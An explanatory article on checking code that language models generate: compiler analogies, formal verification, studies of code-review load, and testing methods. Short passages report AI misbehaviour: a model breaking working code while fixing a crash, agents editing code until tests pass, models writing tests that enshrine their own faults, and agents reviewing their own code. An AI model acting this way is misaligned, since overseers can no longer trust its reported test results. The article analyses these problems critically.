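# Verifying code that AI models write from specifications

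## A model as the step from specification to source code

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write in languages such as C or Rust, into instructions that a processor can run. Source code is usually written from a specification, which states what the program should do in ordinary language or a formal notation. For most of the history of software, people did this writing by hand. Large language models now do much of it, and they produce more code than their users can easily read. Programmers almost never read the instructions a compiler produces. Whether they can also leave a model's code unread depends on what else can check it.

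The chain runs from specification to model to source code to compiler to running program. Take a request for "a function that returns the largest number in a list". A model might answer in C:

```
int largest(const int *a, int n) {
    int m = a[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
    return m;
}
```

The function takes the first element as its candidate, then goes through the rest and replaces the candidate whenever it finds a larger one. A C compiler turns these lines into machine instructions, and given 3, 9 and 4 the program returns 9. But the code also includes choices that the request did not specify. It handles only whole numbers of limited size. If the list is empty, there is no first element, and the function reads memory outside the list. A program that returned zero or reported an error in that case would fit the request equally well.

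"Pre-compiler step" is a convenient name for using a model to turn a specification into source code, which a conventional compiler then translates. It is not an established term, and "precompiler" has an older, narrower meaning. Oracle's Pro*C/C++ precompiler, for example, takes a C program with embedded database queries, replaces each query with calls to a library, and outputs modified source code for the ordinary compiler. It also runs before the compiler, but its input is already a program and it follows fixed rules.

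### Why compiler output can go unread

The C standard defines what each construct in a program may do, and a processor's instructions also have defined meanings. A compiler must translate C into those instructions without changing what the program does, a property known as semantic preservation. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 essay from the security company Trail of Bits, describes this as the compiler's contract, under which the compiler may pick registers or rearrange a loop but has a bug if it accidentally changes the program's behaviour.

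Because the source and target languages are both defined, one can even prove that a compiler meets its contract. Leroy did this in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* for CompCert, which compiles a large subset of C to PowerPC assembly code. The proof was written in a proof assistant, which uses a small trusted program to check every step. The proof guarantees that safety properties proved of the source code also hold for the executable.

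Most compilers come with no such proof, and some of their bugs silently produce a wrong program. Programmers trust them anyway because they are heavily tested and have a working repair process. In a blog post on compilers and models, Eline identifies the repair process as the important difference between the two. Engineers can find the fault in a compiler, fix it, and add a test to check that it has not come back. Nobody can yet trace a bad line of generated code to particular weights in a model and correct them.

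The compiler's guarantee also covers only what the source language can express. Cryptographic code has to take the same time on every input, since an attacker can learn secrets from differences in timing. C has no way to require this, so Trail of Bits had to extend LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, to preserve constant timing.

### Where a model differs

People tend to use the word "nondeterministic" for three different problems: ordinary language is ambiguous, the same prompt can produce different programs, and nothing guarantees that the program preserves the meaning of the prompt. They need separate treatment because solving one does not solve the others.

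Keles, in an essay on whether models are compilers, treats ambiguity as the central problem. A request for a note-taking app describes a huge space of programs, and the person or model writing the code has to choose a data model, error behaviour and a level of security. Even a model that never made mistakes would have to make these choices. Requests for very small programs can be ambiguous too. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses an exercise from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, that asks for the maximum value in a list mixing integers, decimals and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal, but the benchmark's tests required the largest integer. It is hard to call the model's answer a blunder, since the prompt did not contain the information needed to get it right.

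The same prompt can produce different code on different runs because the software around the model chooses tokens by chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), two runs of one prompt may differ in a variable name or use entirely different algorithms.

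Setting the temperature to zero does not, in practice, make a model's output repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that 1,000 runs of a single prompt on a Qwen3 model at temperature zero gave 80 different texts. (The prompt asked about Richard Feynman, not for code, but the mechanism is general.) The texts differed because computers round decimal numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. With routines rewritten to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Anyone who controls the server can therefore remove the randomness, but users of a hosted model have less control.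 *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature at all.

Programs with different text can behave the same way. In the experiments in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the code per experiment, and every version was correct. They differed in variable names, comments and layout.

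The guarantee would still be missing even with an exact prompt and a fixed output. To show this, Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate into Python a C function that adds one to an integer. All three gave the same one-line answer. In C, adding one to the largest representable integer is "undefined behaviour", meaning that the standard permits any result. Python integers have no such limit. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning that none of the models caught. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because the Python program returns the same result as the C program wherever the C result is defined, and the C standard permits any result in the remaining case. The translation is wrong only if the original programmer was relying on how one particular compiler handled that case, and then the problem is again ambiguity.

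The essay's other story illustrates this better. Vendetect, a tool that detects copied code, had crashed for a user, and Claude diagnosed a recursive function as the cause and rewrote it as a loop. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced output and its tests began to fail. The function had been fine. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, on a file system that ignores case. Here the rewrite should have kept the function's behaviour but changed it.

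Richter and Papadakis also give direct evidence that reducing a model's randomness does not resolve ambiguity in the specification. They drew ten programs per task from each of three models, ran them on the benchmark's test inputs, and grouped the programs that behaved alike. When all ten fell into one group and that group was wrong, they called it "detrimental semantic collapse". It affected at least 10% of the MBPP tasks as originally written, and between 23% and 55% of versions rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original tasks, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised the rate from 10.3% to 15.1%. The study tested 2025 models on short exercises. Stronger models may guess better or ask more questions, but they still can't recover a requirement that nobody wrote down.

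### Is a model a compiler?

Writing assembly language used to be a skill, the programmer Haldar notes in *LLMs are compilers*, but good optimising compilers made it irrelevant for most people, and nobody now argues that programs should be written that way. Haldar sees the model as the next such translator, from English to a high-level language. The code it writes is the new assembly, and Haldar expects that models will sooner or later be reliable enough for programmers to stop reading it. Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* adds that the first compilers, in the 1950s, met deep resistance from people used to coding by hand. *Large Language Models* (Marcondes, Almeida and Novais, 2023) explores the same idea academically, treating natural language as a fourth generation of programming language. Programmers would correct a faulty program by changing the prompt, as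 they now change source code rather than assembly. Because one prompt could give two different outputs, Marcondes and colleagues suggested holding the model's internal state constant.

The usual objection to comparing models with compilers is that compilers are deterministic. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies that the analogy was about abstraction and didn't imply that models share every property of compilers. Haldar argues that engineering is largely about building reliable systems from unreliable parts. Programmers already manage unpredictable components, such as garbage collectors that reclaim memory at unpredictable times, threads that run in varying order, and runtimes that decide during execution which code to compile. Haldar would have them manage models in the same way, with clear specifications, tests and feedback loops.

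The components on that list come with guarantees that a bare model lacks. A garbage collector may run at any moment, but it must not reclaim memory that is still in use. Keles gives the example of C's memory allocator, which either returns a block of at least the requested size or reports failure. The programmer gives up control over where the block is located in exchange for that guarantee. When the input is English, no language definition limits how much control the programmer gives up. Keles accepts that models are loosely like compilers, and worries less about errors than about people gradually ending up with software whose important choices they never made.

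*I still care about the code* (2025), an article by a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, rejects the label "compiler" for models and calls them "inferrers" instead. It argues that constraining a model enough to make it predictable may require input that is no longer ordinary language. The article asks developers to imagine being on call for an application and to consider when they would be comfortable deploying a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. The answer depends on the impact of a failure, its probability, and how likely someone is to notice it in time. Leaving code unread may be sensible for a throwaway internal tool, but the author's own minimum is to keep up with the test code.

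One reply to the critics is that conventional programming was never that exact either. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* observes that programmers use libraries on the strength of a short description and a few function signatures, and seldom audit the code underneath. This is true and helps Haldar's case somewhat, but many other people have already run a popular library, whereas a newly generated function may have had no users. The two camps want similar things, since both need checks on the model's output to make the code reliable. Haldar asks for tests and feedback loops, and Trail of Bits asks for tools that can prove that a model's changes kept the intended behaviour.

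### Checking each output instead of the translator

In the 1990s, compiler researchers developed a way to check the output of translators that were deterministic but too complicated to prove correct. A proof about a compiler has to be redone whenever the compiler changes, which discourages people from improving it. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking every run of the compiler instead. An analyzer receives both the source program and the compiled program. If it can show that the compiled program correctly implements the source, it writes out a proof, which is checked by a separate program simple enough to verify almost by inspection. If it cannot, it produces a scenario in which the two programs behave differently. The compiled program is correct if it refines the source, meaning that, after a mapping between the variables of the two programs,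 every observable run of the compiled program is also a possible run of the source program. Their test case was a translation into C from SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to inputs. In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula later did the same for the GNU C compiler, comparing the program before and after each pass. The method doesn't depend on how the translator works, which makes it attractive for models, but it requires a common mathematical framework for the meaning of source and target, and an English prompt doesn't fit in such a framework.

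Proof-carrying code requires whoever supplies a program to prove that it is safe. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed this as a way for an operating system to accept programs from strangers, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the general scheme. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient then computes from the program a logical formula which, if provable, implies that the program is safe, and checks that the enclosed proof proves that formula. Finding a proof may be slow and may need human help, but checking one is quick. The supplier need not be honest, because if someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is also safe. The recipient has to trust only the checker and the policy, an early example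 of what is now called a trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for a proof to count in practice. The policy may also cover very little. Necula's worked example is a routine that adds up the integers in a list, but its policy requires only that the routine read permitted memory and return an integer, so a routine that always returned zero would pass.

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, apply this thinking to a model. The person writes only a formal specification, that is, one in a mathematical notation that a machine can check code against. For the largest number in a list, it states that the list has at least one element, that the result *r* is in the list, and that *x* ≤ *r* for every *x* in the list. A conventional translator turns this into a set of obligations in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier: a program that accepts code only if it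 can establish that the code meets its formal specification. The model then has to write the function and prove that its output meets the specification. It also has to prove that the specification admits some output for every permitted input, and never more than one. Where *pre* is the condition on the input and *q* the relation between input and output, the last requirement reads

∀ *x*, *o*₁, *o*₂ : *pre*(*x*) ∧ *q*(*x*, *o*₁) ∧ *q*(*x*, *o*₂) ⇒ *o*₁ = *o*₂.

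If the verifier rejects the model's work, its error messages go back to the model for another attempt. Code that passes goes to an ordinary compiler. Every caller must prove that its list has an element, so the function never receives the empty list that the C function above mishandled. The model may write a different function each time, but any function that passes returns the same results. The model still determines the code's speed and timing, and even fully verified code can leak a key through its timing.

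### Wrong code and wrong specifications

Henniger and colleagues conclude that no one ever needs to read the generated code. Their argument covers one kind of failure, in which the code departs from the specification. If the model had written the function to start its search for the largest number from zero instead of from the first element, the function would return 0 for the list −5, −2. The verifier would reject this code because no valid proof could show that it meets the specification.

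A specification can also differ from what the person meant. Suppose the person had written *r* ≤ *x* instead of *x* ≤ *r*. The specification would then describe the smallest number instead of the largest. It would be unambiguous, an output would always exist, and a model could easily satisfy it. The verifier would accept a correct proof that the function meets the specification, even though the function does the wrong thing. Proof obligations do expose some mistakes in specifications. Henniger and colleagues found four bugs in a draft specification of their own translator when proofs could not be completed. But proof obligations expose contradictions and gaps, so a specification that is complete and consistent can pass even if it is wrong. *The Specification Spectrum* therefore argues that formal notation moves the need for precision to the specification without removing it.

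Every way of checking code needs a standard of correctness. A test runs the program on chosen inputs, and its standard, called the test oracle, is whatever determines whether the output is correct. The oracle might be an answer worked out by hand, a second program already known to be correct, or a rule. For a program that finds the largest element of a list, the rule could be that the result must be in the list and no element may exceed it. When no oracle is available, some tools sample several programs and ask the user a question only if the programs behave differently. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini and found that between 11% and 49.7% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the benchmark, ended in a wrong program without any question to the user.

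Other checkers examine the code without running it. Such a checker is sound if it never accepts code that has the kind of fault it checks for. A sound checker for memory errors can still accept a function that returns the smallest number when the programmer wanted the largest. A false alarm is a report of a fault that is not there. A checker that rejected every program would be sound but useless, so whether a sound checker is usable depends largely on how many false alarms it raises. The reason for a rejection can also be unclear. When a Djinnlang proof runs out of time, the specification may be impossible to satisfy, the proof may just be hard, or the model may be too weak to find it, and the programmer cannot tell which.

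## How much generated code people can review

Programmers who want to change a shared body of code usually submit a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main version. The reviewer reads the added and removed lines, along with as much of the surrounding code as seems necessary, leaves comments, and either approves the change or sends it back for revision. Someone reviewing the C function above might ask what happens if the list is empty. That matters only if another part of the program ever passes it an empty list, so the reviewer has to know the rest of the program or go and look.

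In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) says most companies do quick code reviews, which research has found mainly help spread knowledge of changes and enforce surface-level rules. Depierre thinks generated code needs something closer to an inspection, in which the reviewer works through the whole change with full attention, because models often make mistakes, sometimes in highly complex code.

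Reviewers also have to judge design. tomassetti.me's *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* describes a request to a coding agent, a tool that can search a codebase, edit several files and run tests without step-by-step direction. The system in the example keeps syntax trees, which are structured representations of program text, in memory, and the agent is asked to keep only the 100 most used there and move the rest to disk. The agent may finish in a few minutes, but the reviewer then has to check whether the trees survive being written to disk and read back, whether the program can ever use an outdated copy, and whether a cache belongs in that part of the system. Tests can catch an outdated copy, but they don't measure how hard the design will be to change later.

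### Reading speed

Depierre takes two limits from empirical research on code review. Reviewers tire after about an hour and then find few further defects, whatever the size of the change. Almost no review faster than 400 lines an hour does well at finding defects. That rate is a maximum, and difficult code takes longer.

In the essay at tomassetti.me, the "review cliff" is the point where a model produces code faster than a person can responsibly understand it. Its example is a twenty-line prompt that yields five thousand lines of code. Reading them would take 12.5 hours at 400 lines an hour, or 25 hours at 200. Depierre guesses that most people can manage two one-hour sessions a day, so the job would take between six and thirteen working days. This is a loose guess because Depierre could find no research on how long reviewers need to recover between sessions.

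Short outputs are easy to review because a person can read a small script in a few minutes and will probably notice if it is wrong. Some large outputs are easy to check too. Someone who asks for a simple marketing website can open it in a browser, click around and decide whether it is good enough without reading the code, but a cache gives them nothing visible to inspect.

### What happened at firms that adopted agents

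The largest body of evidence on review under this kind of load comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a paper by two Harvard doctoral students. It uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The paper has had several versions with different numbers. The version of 4 August 2026 covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include commits (saved changes to code), pull requests, and entries in Jira, where firms list pieces of work and mark them as resolved.

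They use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm adopts coding agents in March and another in September. Between those months, the change in the later firm's output shows roughly how the earlier firm's output would have changed without agents. Subtracting the later firm's change from the earlier firm's change gives an estimate of the agents' effect. "Staggered" means that firms adopt at many different dates, which allows many such comparisons.

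The estimate is right only if early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because adoption dates depended heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot programmes took. Robinson (2026) reports in *Harvard researchers find AI coding agents shifted the bottleneck to code review* that one interviewee's firm approved a tool in about a day, while another interviewee put the average at six to twelve months. Larger firms adopted earlier, but the analysis controls for size. Chen and Stratton expect any remaining bias to make AI look more productive than it is.

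In the August version, agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are on top of any that firms already got from coding assistants, the older tools that suggest code as a person types. Assistants had much smaller effects, and only their 9% increase in commits was statistically significant.

The amount of finished work hardly changed. Chen and Stratton measured it by counting resolved Jira issues, which are marked resolved when their code goes into production. Robinson reports that agents added 0.12 issues per worker per month to a baseline of 3.67, with a standard error of 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 12%, which is consistent with no effect but not with finished work growing as fast as the code. Issues might have become bigger, which would hide real growth, so the researchers had GPT-4o label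 a small sample by size and used a second model to label the rest. They found no change in average size.

According to Robinson, the time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 3.45 days, or 49%, from a baseline of 7.03 days. The share of pull requests that reviewers formally sent back rose by about 12 percentage points from 13%. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, adds that comments per pull request rose 35% and the share of workers doing reviews rose 14%.

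Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the new version, which covers fewer firms but five more months of data.

| | August version | November version, as Woodruff reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
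| Jira issues resolved | +3%, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% (submission to merge) | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The important change is in the estimate for finished work, which is now 13.7%. That is above the August version's upper limit of 12%, so "more code, no more software" is no longer a safe summary. Agents may have improved during the extra months, but the set of firms also changed, and comparing the two versions can't separate these explanations. In both versions, finished work grew far less than code.

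A preliminary version of the study had suggested something similar in less detail. Jellyfish described it as covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and finding faster coding, no apparent loss of quality and no significant increase in features shipped. Jellyfish also wrote that its own data showed pull requests moving through faster, which is hard to reconcile with the slower reviews that Chen and Stratton later found after firms adopted agents.

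*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap between code and finished software in a separate dataset, which matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI use. By the time developers had autonomous agents, their commits were up 180%, but the number of projects was up 50% and releases only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) attributes the gap to human bottlenecks, since AI helps most at the start of development and people still carry out many of the later steps. Review is only one of those steps, so the study gives stronger support to Chen and Stratton's finding of a gap than to their explanation for it.

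### Too much code, poorer drafts or stricter rules

Review slowed by half at these firms, and reading speed alone doesn't explain the delays. Before agents, the average worker in the August data added 5,017 lines a month, about as many as the single prompt in the review-cliff example produces. Agents added another 1,494. At 400 lines an hour, reading the extra lines once would take less than four hours a month. Reviewers read some changes more than once, and some teams have heavier loads than the average, but most of these firms were probably far from the cliff.

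Reviewers may have too many separate changes to get through, in which case firms could add reviewers or ask authors to submit fewer changes. Such an overload would fit the longer waits in the November version, where, by Woodruff's account, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer. But active review also took 58.5% longer once it began, and a longer queue doesn't obviously cause that. Nor does it explain why reviewers sent back a larger share of pull requests and commented more on each one, when the August version found no growth in the size of pull requests. Overloaded reviewers might be expected to comment less.

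Poorer drafts would better explain the extra comments and rejections. In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI can change both the quality of the code that reaches review and the speed at which engineers produce it. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which the magazine labels as AI-generated, favours this explanation and argues that adding reviewers would then address the wrong problem. The drafts would have to improve, through better models or more checking before submission. The article concedes that the data are firm-wide averages, so they don't show whether the AI-written pull requests were the ones that needed more repair.

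*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that in December 2025 CodeRabbit compared 320 open-source pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people alone, and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI group. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it has an interest in the result. The two groups may also have differed in the kind of work they contained, and the agents of late 2026 are newer than the ones CodeRabbit studied.

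Firms may also have tightened their rules. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Pipeline Mag adds that only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week. Such a rule lengthens the wait for approval and probably leads to more revisions, even if the code is no worse. The remedy would be to let more people approve changes or to apply the rule to fewer changes. Woodruff points out, though, that this is one anecdote from 21 interviews.

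All three could be true at once. A firm could check how much each applies to it by comparing AI-written and human-written pull requests that went to the same reviewers under the same rules. Hiring may not help much even where volume is the problem. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and new employees take time to learn it.

Woodruff had written that most teams respond to much more code by approving it without a proper look, but withdrew the claim after seeing the data in the revision. Reviews had become longer, and the paper estimates that firms cut coding labour by 22.7% and raised review labour by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff thinks the delay comes from reviewers catching faults and sending them back. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Bug reports in Jira are a poor measure of outages, the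 paper has no data on incidents, and companies that pay to have their engineering measured may be more disciplined than others.

Data from another vendor, Faros AI, look much worse. Faros followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani reports that the ratio of incidents to pull requests rose 242.7%, and that pull requests merged without review rose 31.3%. Osmani finds the rise in unreviewed merges hardest to dismiss because nobody decided to stop reviewing. Without the starting level, however, a 31.3% rise could mean going from 3% of pull requests to 4%, or from 30% to nearly 40%. Faros also sells products in this market, as Osmani acknowledges. Its results differ from Chen and Stratton's on whether more faults get through, but the two measure faults too differently for either to refute the other.

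Pressure to speed up review will probably grow. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated software output to 2031 and got a rise of 57.8% if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by raising the threshold for automatic approval or setting targets for time to merge. On a dashboard, this would look the same as people actually understanding changes faster.

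### What reviewers understand and what they miss

Reviewers' accounts suggest that they already approve a lot of code they only partly understand. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, and a finding that human reviewers are overstretched helps sell its product. Of the respondents, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Reviews had become slower since adopting AI according to 38%, while 25% said they had become faster.

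Most respondents, 82%, said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. So "manual review" often means something well short of an inspection. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. (In 47% of cases respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code the same agents wrote, which raises separate problems.)

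The survey's results also differ from Chen and Stratton's on whether pull requests have grown, which matters for the explanations above. In the survey, 67% of respondents said pull requests had grown larger, whereas the August version found no significant growth in the records. The survey is more recent and may reflect a real change since March 2026. However, it recorded impressions, and people who feel overwhelmed by reviews may overestimate how big each one is.

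These figures don't measure how many faults reviewers miss, because comments and rejections record only the faults that somebody noticed. To measure that directly, researchers would have to plant known faults in code, give it to reviewers and count how many they find. They could also tell only half the reviewers that a model wrote the code, to test whether knowing this makes people review it more or less strictly.

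Depierre cites only "tentative evidence" that people reviewing generated code find fewer defects while being more confident that they have found them all. That confidence fits poorly with the LeadDev survey, in which most people admitted to doubts, though someone can doubt their grasp of AI code in general and still feel sure about the change they are reviewing. Depierre also notes that the limit of 400 lines an hour comes from people reading human-written code. It might be too high for code from a model, but there is no good evidence either way.

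### Whether reading can be the safeguard

Depierre concludes that teams can't solve the unreliability of models by reviewing everything. If every line must be inspected, a developer working with a model can write, review and commit a few thousand lines a day at most, and realistically fewer than a thousand, including tests, configuration and boilerplate. A team must either stay within that limit, giving up most of the speed it hoped for, or stop reviewing properly.

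Depierre's own numbers imply that people can review more code than this suggests. Two one-hour sessions a day at 400 lines an hour cover 800 lines, while the average worker in Chen and Stratton's August data added roughly 240 lines per working day before agents arrived. Reviewers could therefore keep up with about three times the old output, if they spent two hours every day on concentrated reading and the code was easy. The limit matters much more for people who want thousands of lines from each prompt than for people who use a model to write somewhat more than before.

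The essay is also dated, since Depierre wrote most of it about a year before publishing it in July 2026. It compares models to interns whose work is always more or less wrong, whereas Osmani, writing in June 2026, describes agents' code as often solid and well formatted. Better code gives reviewers fewer faults to catch, but it doesn't make them any faster, and they may find it harder to stay alert for faults that seldom appear.

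Osmani accepts that reading can't keep up but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Osmani argues that code review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Now that code is written faster than it can be read, confidence that a change is right is scarce, and skill at establishing it is more valuable than before. According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, similarly said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows the team down any more and that verification, review and security have become the bottlenecks.

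Osmani attributes the gap between two figures from the analytics company GitClear to code review, but the figures have different baselines. Daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users, while their real productivity gain of about 12% is relative to their own productivity a year earlier. Stronger developers may have adopted AI first and already been producing more code, so the gap doesn't measure how much productivity is lost to review.

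The case for review doesn't depend on that figure, though. Osmani would have a solo developer with no users rely mostly on tests, and a team maintaining an old system that handles money read far more of the code. Osmani also has agents sort incoming pull requests so that people can focus on the ones that need their attention. Besides catching faults, reading each other's changes used to teach teams how their systems fit together, and a team that stops reading loses that knowledge even if every change is correct.

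Depierre and Osmani both assume that people will read the code. The essay at tomassetti.me suggests giving them something shorter. A person and a model would first work out a precise description of the change in a domain-specific language, a small language designed for one kind of problem. The person would review that description, perhaps a few dozen lines long, and tools would check it. Then a conventional generator, which always gives the same output for the same input, would produce most of the code. Reading would take minutes instead of days, and a fault in the generator could be found and fixed once for everyone, as with a compiler. But someone has to design the language and build the generator first, which is Tomassetti's business, and that is a lot of work for a problem that comes up only once.

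## Testing the generated code

A computer can run thousands of tests while a reviewer reads one page, and unlike the reviewer, it doesn't tire. But the tests are only as good as their oracle, the standard used to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The main kinds of test get their oracles from different sources, so they differ in how much of the specification they can check.

### Where the oracle comes from

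To write a worked example, someone chooses an input and writes down the output the code should give. For instance, a function that finds the largest number in a list should return 9 when given 3, 9 and 4. A worked example specifies the correct output exactly, but it covers only one input, and someone has to work out each answer.

In property-based testing, a person writes a rule that every output must obey, and a tool generates inputs and checks the rule on each. The obvious rule for a sorting function is that the output must be in order. Here it is in Python, with a wrong sorting function:

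```
def in_order(ys):
    return all(ys[i] <= ys[i + 1] for i in range(len(ys) - 1))

def bad_sort(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

`bad_sort` always passes a test that only checks order, because its output is in order for every list of numbers. But it uses `set`, which removes repeats, so it turns the list 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would catch this bug, but a function that repeats the first element the right number of times would still pass. The full rule is that the output is in order and contains each element exactly as often as the input does.

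Even the full rule can catch a bug only if the test inputs trigger it. If the tool drew lists of ten numbers evenly from all 32-bit integers, only about one list in a hundred million would contain a repeat, and `bad_sort` would almost certainly pass. A good generator is designed to produce small numbers and repeats.

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs, usually with the weakest oracle, which is that the program must not crash. It needs no specification, so it is easy to apply to anything that reads files or text. With a memory checker attached, a fuzzer would soon find that the C function reads outside an empty list, but it couldn't detect a wrong answer. Crashes can also be false alarms. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a research review, notes that a generated driver, the small program that feeds inputs to a library, may crash because it misuses the library.

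The last option is to run the new program alongside an existing one and look for differences. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) presented Csmith, which generates random C programs for testing compilers. If the same valid program behaves differently when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. Comparison can check the exact output for any input without anyone working out the correct answer. But it can't find a mistake that both programs share, and most new software has no existing program to compare with.

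### What a clean run is worth

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in real use. If testers draw *n* of those inputs at random, the chance that every test passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a program that handles a million requests a day could still fail a thousand times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

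The calculation assumes that the test inputs come from the same mix as real use and that each is drawn independently. It also assumes that the oracle catches every failure and that nobody has adjusted the program to pass these particular tests.

Tests that a model generates usually break all of these assumptions. A model asked for tests picks typical cases and familiar edge cases, which is a sensible way to look for bugs but doesn't give a random sample of real inputs. Three thousand tests may be variations on thirty ideas, and if the variations on each idea always pass or fail together, *n* is effectively 30 and the bound is 10%. Some of the expected outputs may also be wrong. And a coding agent normally edits the code until the tests pass, so the final pass rate partly reflects that editing. Someone who wants to use the bound should record real inputs, keep them away from the agent, and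 run them once after the last change.

### Testing the tests

Coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, is a common but weak measure of a test suite. The single test 3, 9, 4 executes every line of the C function.

Mutation testing is a stricter check. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. In the C function, changing `>` to `<` makes it return 3 for the list 3, 9, 4, so the test catches the fault. But a mutant whose loop stops one element early still returns 9, as does one that starts the search from zero instead of the first element, so both survive. Adding a test with the list −5, −2 and the expected answer −2 catches both. Some mutants can't be caught. For example, changing `>` to `>=` has no effect on the result,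 so someone has to recognise that this mutant is harmless or accept a score below 100%.

A high mutation score means that the tests would probably detect a change to the code, but not that the code was correct to begin with. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that the scores correlated strongly with the ability to detect bugs when models wrote their tests from correct code. When the code is faulty, a model can mistake the faulty behaviour for the intended behaviour. In one example from the study, the test written from the correct version required a result to be true, and the test written from the faulty version required it to be false. A suite full of tests like the second could still have an excellent mutation score. According to *LLM-Based Test Generation*, the scores can help compare models where the code is reasonably assumed correct,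 but they are less reliable as a guide to whether tests will find existing bugs. This limits their use for newly generated code, where existing bugs are the main concern.

### When the model writes its own tests

Suppose a model has written the largest-number function to start from zero, so it returns 0 for the inputs −5 and −2 instead of −2. If the model then follows its own code to work out what the function should return, it will write a test with 0 as the expected output. That test passes now and will fail when somebody fixes the function.

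Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests that models write before any code with tests they write after faulty code. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempt each task from three sets of Python problems ten times. For each task, they kept the wrong solution that failed the fewest reference tests, excluding programs that crashed or failed more than half of them. Tests the models wrote before any code found 25% of the faults, and tests they wrote after the faulty code found about 14%. Prompting the models to reason step by step didn't appear to help.

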